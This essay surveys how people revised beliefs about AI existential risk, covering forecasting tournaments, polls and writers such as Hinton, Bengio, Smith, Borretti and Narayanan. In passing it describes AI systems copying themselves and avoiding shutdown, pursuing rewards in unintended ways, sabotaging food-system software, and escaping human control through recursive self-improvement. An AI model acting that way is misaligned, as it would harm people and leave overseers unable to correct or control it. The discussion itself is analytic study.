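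The organisers chose eleven people from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters. The project called this group "AI skeptics", but "risk sceptics" is more accurate, because their median estimate of the chance of powerful AI by 2100 was 90%. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected all of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them.

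The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The risk sceptics read a series of essays arguing for taking AI risk seriously, and most of them also questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median risk sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

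Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, once at the start and once at the end:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The risk sceptics did not clearly move in either direction. Their median rose slightly, but their average fell. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more went up only to correct a typing error. The group's highest estimate dropped from 3% to 2%, which is enough by itself to lower the average of eleven such small numbers.

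The concerned group moved more consistently, with six people lowering their estimates and nobody raising theirs. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had come out in March, and politicians were reacting to it during the project. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because public awareness had grown and leading figures in the field had signed a statement about the danger. The three had revised a supporting assumption, that society would respond badly, and could still hold all their earlier beliefs about AI itself.

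Of the other three, one gave no reason. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that falls short of one, which is little evidence of more confidence in human control. Only the third gave a reason that bears on a core premise. This person had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and many in the concerned group used those extinctions as a guide to what a more intelligent AI might do to people.

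The size of the convergence depends on the scale. The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points but by about 8% in log-odds. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the risk sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. The discussions may have contributed little even to this small change. The project had no comparison group that followed the same news for eight weeks without talking to the other side.

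Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, the organisers asked everybody for the three best arguments on each side, and each group described the other's case much as the other group did. The concerned participants knew the risk sceptics' arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong in turn and that killing everyone is very hard. The risk sceptics knew the argument that many different goals favour seeking power. It is therefore implausible that either group hadn't heard the other's case. Some participants still complained that the other side had misread them, though, and people can list an argument without appreciating its strength.

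With only 22 people, the project can't show how most optimists and pessimists respond to argument. The organisers also picked people whose views were far apart and left out anyone likely to answer between 1% and 10%. People in that middle range may be easier to persuade. The risk sceptics had just spent four months in the tournament without changing their minds much, so argument had already had a chance to persuade them before the project began.

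### What the two groups disagreed about

Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive this century, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But they disagreed about when, if ever, AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045. The median risk sceptic said 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said never.

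The same difference in timing appeared when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below four on a ten-point scale.

| When the first of these happens | Concerned | Risk sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
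| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The figures are medians, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. Over a thousand years the groups nearly agree, putting the chance of disaster at 40% and 30%. Nobody can check a forecast for the year 3000, and several participants said theirs were rough. Still, people who see a 30% chance of disaster are not optimists in the usual sense. One risk sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that most of humanity would die as to a 25% chance. For someone who thinks this way, moving from 25% to 20% would not change what should be done.

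The two groups disagreed most about whether an AI would have dangerous goals of its own. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, about 600 times the risk sceptics' 0.02%. For extinction caused by people misusing AI, the concerned group's estimate was 0.5%, about 17 times the sceptics' 0.03%. The sceptics thought the two routes to extinction were about equally unlikely, while the concerned group thought intentional extinction by AI was far more likely than extinction through misuse.

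Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to beliefs that have nothing to do with AI. The risk sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so a sudden end to humanity would be very unusual. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to mammoths and other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. The risk sceptics thought such arguments were a poor guide to the future and said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them.

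Eight weeks of discussion may have achieved so little because the concerned group relied largely on the kind of argument that the risk sceptics trusted least. A demonstration might have narrowed the gap between the groups more, though no single event would have narrowed it much. The best question they found for the years to 2030 was whether testers would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

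Some events would push members of the same camp in different directions. The participants considered what they would think if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance, and the median risk sceptic 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried about a catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Both groups were split, because some people saw a boom as proof that people could control very capable AI, and others saw it as proof that very capable AI had arrived.

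Each group also said it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people would take a change of mind among thinkers they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though it could also be conformity. Relying on trusted peers in this way is sensible for any one person, but if everybody waits for their peers to change their minds first, a group can hold an assumption for longer than any of its members would alone.

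### Is the AI dispute unusually stubborn?

Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to end similarly. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. Most of these scholars had run experiments together and had results to look at, unlike the people in the AI project. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. One said that people just open their minds a little wider.

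These figures probably make collaboration look more persuasive than it is. The scholars were describing their own projects from memory, and nobody had measured their beliefs beforehand. The researchers approached 87 people, and none of those who replied had abandoned a project. Nobody said the results had favoured the opponent's theory over their own, while five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. The two sides of an experiment can't both have won, so at least some of these scholars were judging the evidence by what they already believed.

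One of the neutral arbiters gave a more charitable explanation. The arbiter had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not warranted it, because each side usually turned out to be right under some conditions. If a theory holds in some settings and fails in others, its supporters should keep a narrower version of it. Likewise, AI systems might be easy to control in a bank but hard to control in a laboratory that is using them to build their successors, in which case neither camp should expect to convert the other.

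### Newcomers and audiences

People with less invested in the subject can change their views much faster. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against developing superintelligence. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the case for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and then took questions from the audience.

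Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience before and after. They asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody interfered much with the companies building it. People chose one of seven ranges. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and their average from 50.5% to 56.9%. But 61% of them chose the same range twice, and the less people had heard about the subject before, the further they moved on average:

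| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The four groups had begun with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with better-informed people. One explanation, based on Bayes' rule, is that an argument can only move someone who hasn't already taken it into account, and those who had read a great deal about AI risk had probably heard most of what Soares said. Another is that newcomers were less able to spot weaknesses in the case. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh Kestin's objections, but two people are far too few to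 show how experts respond.

There are other reasons not to make too much of this event. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study of how persuasive it was. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. They answered the second time before going home, so the poll can't show whether the newcomers still felt the same a month later. Newcomers also grew more confident in their answers, as one would expect after a good lecture whether or not its argument was sound.

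At a public debate that Munk Debates held in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. A clear majority of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark both before and after the debate, but LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules because their share of the vote grew. The swing was 3% according to the results in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, and 4% according to the blog Global Nerdy.

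Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure was the net swing between two votes. The votes recorded totals and didn't follow individuals, so they can't show how many people changed their minds. If 20% had moved one way and 17% the other, the swing would also have been 3%. The swing also doesn't show that LeCun and Mitchell were more persuasive. Suppose two-thirds of an audience starts out on one side, and each team then converts a tenth of its opponents. The majority falls from 66.7% to 63.3% because it has more people to lose, so the minority gains more than three points even though both teams argued equally well.

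### When the forecasts came due

By 2025, events had settled some of the questions from the 2022 tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the predictions with the outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

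| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A pessimist could argue from this that we should trust the specialists about extinction, which they worry about more, because they were right about AI's progress. But the four outcomes were not independent, since all of them followed from language models improving faster than expected. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the specialists by a factor of between two and four. If they had been independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the specialists would have given this combination of results about 65 times the chance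 that the superforecasters did.

The institute ranked the participants by their accuracy on all 38 questions and found almost no correlation between accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

This is partly because the 38 questions covered much more than AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. The specialists had predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters had predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

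A person could also score well by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about things that change slowly. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The risk sceptics based their low estimates for AI on the same assumption, so a good score on these questions can't show that the assumption is safe to rely on when the question is about something unprecedented.

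Even a perfect record on AI benchmarks would leave most of the pessimists' case untested. A model's gold medal in mathematics is evidence about how fast capabilities grow, but none of the four benchmark results bears directly on whether a very capable system would seek power or whether people could stop it. An optimist who was badly wrong about the Olympiad can still believe, without contradiction, that people will keep control, as long as that belief never depended on AI being weak.

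Optimists can't simply point to the record either. Many people took the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate seriously because of their past accuracy, but on these questions the superforecasters were no more accurate than specialists in their own fields. The absence of a correlation is also provisional, because it rests on only 38 questions and the next group won't resolve until 2030. One of those is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

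### The same people nine months later

The tournament shows that people were surprised by AI's progress, but not how they responded. A newer project from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, can show this because it regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a question that the panel asked in its first wave, in the summer of 2025, and repeated in its eighth, between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

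The question was how important AI will have become by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (technology of the century), agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. Each person assigned a probability to each level, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

| Group | Average level in 2025 | Average level in 2026 | Change |
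|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters' most common first choice changed from technology of the decade in 2025 to technology of the century in 2026. Nobody had organised calls between opponents or asked anyone to summarise the other side's case. Nine months of events did more to bring these two groups together on AI's importance than the discussions of 2022 and 2023 did on AI risk, although importance may be easier to agree on.

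The institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, but this overstates how settled their views were. One point on this scale separates credit cards from electricity, so someone who moved from 7.1 to 8.0 had changed their view of AI a good deal and was still counted in the 74%. Another 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. Although the averages rose only modestly, a fair number of people moved in opposite directions after seeing the same nine months of events.

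The panel may still be revising its forecasts too slowly. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the record was one and a half hours, according to METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, so both expected the record to double in eight months. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which meant the record had doubled in under three weeks.

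The superforecasters revised their belief that AI's effects by 2040 would be fairly modest. Some capability sceptics rely on that belief, but most optimists don't. The results don't show a change of mind about danger, because a technology could reach level 9 by curing most diseases or by killing most people. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, but that question was asked only once, so we can't tell whether those shares were rising or falling.

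### Why repeated polls are not enough

The most often quoted surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run them several times since 2016. One question in the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, was about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. Kestin and Soares adapted their Harvard question from this one, and their audience's initial estimate was about ten times the median researcher's.

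AI Impacts asks similar questions in each survey but doesn't follow the same people. In 2022, the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In 2023, the date was 2047. Many researchers surely changed their minds after ChatGPT, but some of the thirteen-year shift may come from people who had always expected faster progress and were answering for the first time. The field was growing quickly, and the 2023 survey invited authors from six conferences and journals, up from two in 2022.

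An unchanged result is just as ambiguous. If the median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5% in two surveys, perhaps nobody changed their estimate, or perhaps half of the researchers became more worried and half less. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows that people can move in opposite directions like this. If the institute had questioned new people in 2026, it would have seen the averages rise by a few tenths of a point, but it would have missed everyone who lowered their estimate. The method Sobchuk and Beheim used on novelists to separate newcomers from converts also requires data on who stayed and how much they changed.

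The same problem affects any comparison between the tournament and the panel. In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal in 2035, five years later than the specialists did. In 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than its experts did. Superforecasters may have gone from expecting slower progress than the experts to expecting faster progress, but the questions and at least some of the people were different. The panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than the tournament's AI specialists did.

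Matched panels can also mislead, because some people drop out. At Harvard, 40 people answered only the first poll and 24 only the second. If the people who left early were those Soares had annoyed, the rest would look more persuadable than the whole audience was. Researchers can compare the first answers of people who stayed with those of people who left, which they can't do when each survey questions new people.

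### Which beliefs moved

Among experienced forecasters, beliefs about how much AI will matter changed most, probably because of AI's progress. Pessimists in the 2023 project also revised their view of how governments and the public would respond, within weeks of the first signs. News can contradict both kinds of belief fairly quickly. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates of the danger itself after a single evening, but they had few settled assumptions to defend, and nobody knows how long the change lasted.

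The beliefs that hardly moved were about whether a very capable AI would have dangerous goals and how far to trust a long theoretical argument. The studies don't show that these beliefs can't change. The 2023 project lasted eight weeks and gave the risk sceptics mainly arguments, when they had asked for demonstrations. The panel covered nine months of rapid progress, but the question it repeated was about AI's importance rather than its dangers. A superforecaster who used to compare AI to credit cards and now compares it to electricity has changed their mind about its importance, but could still think people can keep it under control, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, who also compare AI to electricity.

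## Which assumptions have AI optimists and capability sceptics revised?

Surveys can count how many people changed their minds about AI, but they rarely record why. Some people explain their reasons in public, but they are a biased sample because they chose to speak up and dramatic conversions attract readers. Some members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel came to see AI as less important, but hardly anyone publishes an essay about a change like that. Public accounts can therefore show how people revise their assumptions, but they can't be used to estimate how many people do so.

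### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to overtake human intelligence, but no longer thought so. Chatbots had surprised him, and he also pointed out that identical copies of a digital network can each learn from different data and then pool what they learn by sharing their weights, which brains cannot do. He had long assumed that making networks more like brains would improve them, but now suspected that networks already had a better way of learning.

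Hinton was never much of an optimist, though people often describe this as an optimist's conversion. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that he didn't expect such AI before 2070, and that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. By 2023 he had changed the date and replaced a supporting assumption about brains, but he had held his premise about control since at least 2015. He has since looked for exceptions to that premise. In 2025 he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, because a baby manages to control its mother.

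Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, changed his views more. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and his colleagues had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. His earlier estimate had allowed him to assume that researchers had plenty of time to make AI safe. He had known the arguments about dangerous AI for years, and he admitted that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work might do great harm.

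Bengio's conduct changed too. He signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, moved his research towards safety, and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI without goals of its own. Of the five outcomes, this is the closest to giving up a core assumption, because his policy views and his work changed along with his forecast.

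### Four writers who changed their minds

Shortly after ChatGPT came out, the economist Noah Smith wrote that large language models would not destroy the human race because all they could do was talk, so they would have to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach people how. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published on Noahpinion in February 2026, he says he missed that computer code is a language too. A model that writes and runs software can act without persuading anyone.

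Smith points out that his old post would still be correct if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". Hubert Dreyfus used a similar defence when a computer beat him at chess, but Smith also calls his oversight "a big miss". Recognising it led him to a danger he had not considered, which is that an AI could starve people without using robots if it sabotaged the software that farming and food processing depend on. He argues that nearly every tractor and food-processing machine in rich countries runs on software, and that AI will soon write that software.

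Smith's readers noticed his darker tone and asked what had changed his mind. He said it was partly that his rabbit was ill and he was in a bad mood. He had always expected something posthuman to replace humanity eventually, and he still expects it to be friendly. He thinks an AI able to run mines, chip factories and robots without people would also understand that peaceful coexistence is a better bet than genocide. Smith replaced a supporting assumption, that language models only talk, and became less confident of a safe outcome, though he gives no probability. He kept the assumption that an AI capable enough to replace people would choose coexistence, but this is little reassurance about his new scenario, because an AI could wreck farm software long before it was wise enough to make that choice.

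The political scientist Francis Fukuyama seems to have revised his views less. In *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, Fukuyama (2025) mocked Silicon Valley's worship of very clever people and argued that AI cannot build a new society by itself. In *Delegation and Destruction*, another column for the magazine Persuasion, he writes that learning more about AI's possible future has made him "better appreciate the real dangers". He does not cite a particular event. His wording suggests that he is less confident of a good outcome but has not given up a core assumption.

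Fukuyama still rejects claims that AI will bring explosive economic growth. This is consistent with his new worry, because intelligence that can't build a society on its own may still be able to damage one. Other writers accept rapid progress in AI but doubt that the economy will keep up. *FP! Week In Review #41*, published by Faster, Please! in July 2026, accepts that superintelligence could come fairly soon but calls the economics of the *AI 2040* scenario absurd. In that scenario, the economy grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037.

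The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman used to be a capability sceptic. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), he recalls agreeing when critics called ChatGPT "spicy autocomplete", and thinking that young researchers who worried about rogue AI were wasting their talent. When AI kept doing things the critics had ruled out, he compared the two sides' predictions. The engineer Dan Luu had checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a well-known critic of the industry, and found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, had correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots and AI agents would browse the web.

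Bregman gave up the core assumption of capability sceptics, that present methods do not lead to very powerful AI. His comparison supports this change, although he chose an unusually bad forecaster for one side and an unusually good one for the other. It offers much less support for his conclusion about catastrophe. Bregman grants that the pessimists' correct predictions were about AI's capabilities. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI's effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has acknowledged. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to how worried they were.

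The evidence Bregman cites in November 2026 may also not be what changed his mind. He mentions more than 700 mathematics papers that OpenAI published that autumn, and a report on Anthropic by the testing organisation METR that was less than a week old. But he was already warning of existential risk in his last Reith Lecture, which Ideas carried in January in *Why AI needs limits so humans can flourish* (2026). In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, published in August, he accused the political left of denying AI's progress. Despite his alarm, he rejected a moratorium because he thought developers would build their data centres elsewhere.

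In *The Education of a Doomer*, the programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) describes the assumptions he gave up and what replaced each one. He used to think that people would find work after AGI because earlier automation had made the world richer. He changed his mind after thinking through the politics. Factory workers can strike and truck drivers can stop deliveries, but people whose work nobody needs can't put pressure on a government by withholding it. As with Drexler's nanomachines, he revised his view by working out the consequences of something he already believed possible, not in response to an event.

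He had also hoped that alignment would be an ordinary engineering problem. Early language models seemed to understand human morality, and their failures were small. He thinks this changed around 2024, when developers came to rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. In his view, this training has made models more capable, harder to understand and more inclined to pursue rewards in ways their makers did not want. Serious incidents have made him more worried.

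His most basic change of view was about control. He had "implicitly believed" that people would want to stay in charge of AI, but he now expects them to hand over power, some because rivals who rely on AI outcompete them and others because they think AI makes better decisions. He describes evidence that accumulated slowly: an AI-written paper against using language models in mathematics, colleagues who no longer learn to program, and people who consult ChatGPT before every major decision.

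These observations are weaker evidence than they seem. An AI-written paper, software patch and newspaper article may all reflect the same fact, that AI writing takes little effort to produce, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Letting AI write a project description also doesn't mean agreeing to be governed by it. Still, Borretti is a clear case of someone giving up a core assumption. He noticed a premise he had never examined, rejected it, and changed his views on jobs, alignment and politics as well.

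### "More capable" and "more dangerous"

| Person | Found AI more capable than expected | Found AI more dangerous than expected | Closest of the five outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Yes | Danger is nearer, for a reason he already accepted | New date and supporting assumption |
| Bengio | Yes | Yes | Core assumption given up |
| Smith | Yes | Yes, by a new route | New supporting assumption |
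| Fukuyama | Unclear | Yes | Lower confidence |
| Bregman | Yes | Yes | Core assumption about capability given up |
| Borretti | He already took AGI seriously | Yes | Core assumption given up |

Most of these people made both revisions, but one can happen without the other. Borretti became more worried without first discovering that AI was more powerful than he had thought. The reverse also happens. In *The Five Stages of AI Grief* (Social Europe, November 2026), an academic describes having clung to the belief that judgement and imagination would remain human. That belief gave way after a chatbot, asked how a White House adviser should handle a shortage of carers, wrote a detailed memo with costings and added a political strategy nobody had requested. The academic worries about human skills rather than extinction, and recommends deliberate limits on the use of AI so that people do not lose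 the understanding that comes from doing intellectual work themselves.

The writer Robert Wright had a similar surprise in 2023, according to Fortune (2026). He gave GPT-4 a complicated story about a student and a professor and asked what the student would feel at the end. The model answered "schadenfreude", and Wright concluded that it could take another person's perspective. The answer is some evidence of skill at reading people, but it doesn't show how the system would use that skill, which helps with both caring for people and swindling them.

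The chance of an AI catastrophe is roughly the chance that very powerful AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Suppose a sceptic thinks powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and would then have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her overall estimate is 0.5%. If she raises the chance of arrival to 90% after seeing new models, her overall estimate rises to 0.9%. She has good reason to be a little more worried, but she hasn't changed her mind about whether people can control powerful AI. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe after arrival at 20%, the same revision would raise the overall estimate from 10% to 18%.

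News about capabilities has even less effect on people who already expected powerful AI, like the risk sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Someone who went from 90% sure that powerful AI would arrive to certain would raise their overall estimate of the risk by only a ninth, unless they also changed their estimate of how dangerous it would be. That estimate could go up or down, because faster progress leaves less time to build safeguards, but more capable AI systems might help people build them.

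### LeCun and Marcus

Some of Yann LeCun's forecasts about language models have failed. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table. He concluded that a model trained on text would never learn this, however large it became. Within about a year, chatbots could answer such questions.

In talks in 2023 he gave a more mathematical objection. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of leading the answer away from every correct continuation, an answer of *n* tokens has only this chance of being right:

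(1 − *e*)ⁿ

By LeCun's formula, a 1,000-token answer with a 1% error rate per token has about a 0.004% chance of being correct. But the formula holds only if errors are independent and the model can't recover from one. Models trained to reason can notice a mistake and try again, and by July 2025 they could write proofs good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The argument that language models could not produce long, correct answers therefore failed, although LeCun had said that only a major redesign could fix the problem, and he might count this training as one.

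LeCun's larger claim is that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, because understanding the physical world requires a different kind of learning. A gold medal in mathematics does not refute that. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems that learn how the world behaves, which puts his belief to a practical test. His confidence in human control rests on a separate argument, that engineers can build obedience into a machine. He could still be right about that even if language models did reach human-level intelligence.

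Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. Language models have kept improving for more than four years since then, so anyone who took the essay to mean that they would soon stop was wrong. His complaint about reliability has held up better, because models still invent facts. He maintains that fixing this will take a combination of neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and he can cite current systems that run code or consult databases as a step in that direction. Defenders of neural networks can reply that a network decides when to use those tools, so both sides can count the same systems as a success.

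At the end of 2024, Marcus also bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Losing would count heavily against his view of AI's capabilities, but he could win even if AI became very powerful.

Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter and urged the Senate to regulate AI, although critics often group him with LeCun because both disparage language models. He worries about what unreliable systems and irresponsible companies will do, a concern that doesn't require believing in superintelligence.

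### Narayanan and Kapoor hold their ground

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor still think that slow adoption by workplaces and institutions, rather than AI's abilities, limits how fast AI changes society. In a July 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan used software engineering as his test case because AI has advanced furthest there. He said that AI now writes most of the code, but that the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps a little more slowly than before.

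Narayanan explains this by dividing mental work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. For a software engineer, the middle part is writing and fixing code, and AI has shortened that part. People still have to choose which problem is worth solving, check the product, fit it into a customer's systems and answer for it if it fails. He says these tasks have expanded to fill the time saved.

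Mounk asked whether that was just a stage. AI agents might learn to choose problems and check their own work, and new companies might organise themselves around such agents from the start. It is too early to tell from the employment figures. They do count against the prediction that engineers would become obsolete once AI wrote the code, which is a success for Narayanan's side. But Narayanan also expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the work in between. No amount of automation could refute this if every job AI takes over is counted as specifiable after the fact. A better test would be whether the number of people doing the deciding and delivering falls.

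Narayanan and Kapoor's work has changed emphasis over the years. Watters (2026), in *Refusing “Normal Technology”*, notes that their theory followed a book called *AI Snake Oil*, and comparing AI to electricity may seem a long way from that book. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a change of subject, from exposing dubious products already in use to looking ahead. Their list of essays also includes one from June 2024 subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when." Their present thesis does not rely on that claim about capabilities.

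Narayanan and Kapoor used to attribute the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast to a cognitive bias, in which whatever change people are living through feels bigger than the last one. In their 2025 guide, they say they were wrong. People came to the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and connections faster, but a new AI feature reaches every user at once, and each of them has to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes adoption feel much faster but speeds it up only slightly, so they have replaced a supporting assumption and kept their core one.

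Recursive self-improvement is a harder test for them. They have conceded that it would make them more likely to be wrong, but they expect their framework to survive it because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart showing that its AI led 26% of the company's AI research tasks in August, up from about 1% in the spring. Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI is far from automating the whole research process, and that even automating the process would not necessarily speed up progress. He added that people would remain a bottleneck, which he thought was good because it kept them in control.

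In the same note he wrote that human control could break down in "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people. He suggested regulating that loop instead of the amount of computing power developers use. This is more specific than the earlier concession, and it gives others a way to check the claim that people can keep control, because he has said where it could fail. He may always have believed this, and he still denies that the loop would lead to superintelligence.

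Ramez Naam, a futurist, is usually a strong optimist about technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post that Smith published in September 2026, he estimates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If each unit of progress leads to *r* further units, which lead to *r*² more, and so on, the total is 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1 and has no limit when *r* reaches 1. Naam's estimate corresponds to an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, which turns one unit into only 1.11 to 1.25. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Smith, introducing the post, called himself agnostic and said the AI of 2040 would look godlike either way.

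METR's November report found that Anthropic was probably improving its models "on well-specified tasks" at about twice the earlier rate, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Bregman reports both figures as facts, but Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to the 80% figure and that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence. Critics quoted by Hyperdimensional add that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities.

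If the estimate is right, AI already plays a large part in how Anthropic improves its AI, which should worry Narayanan and Kapoor more than any benchmark score. This does not meet the condition Narayanan gave, because people still direct the research. The figures are also not enough to tell whether this cycle of AI improving AI would sustain itself, which depends on how much each gain speeds up the next.

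### Optimists who answered the alarm

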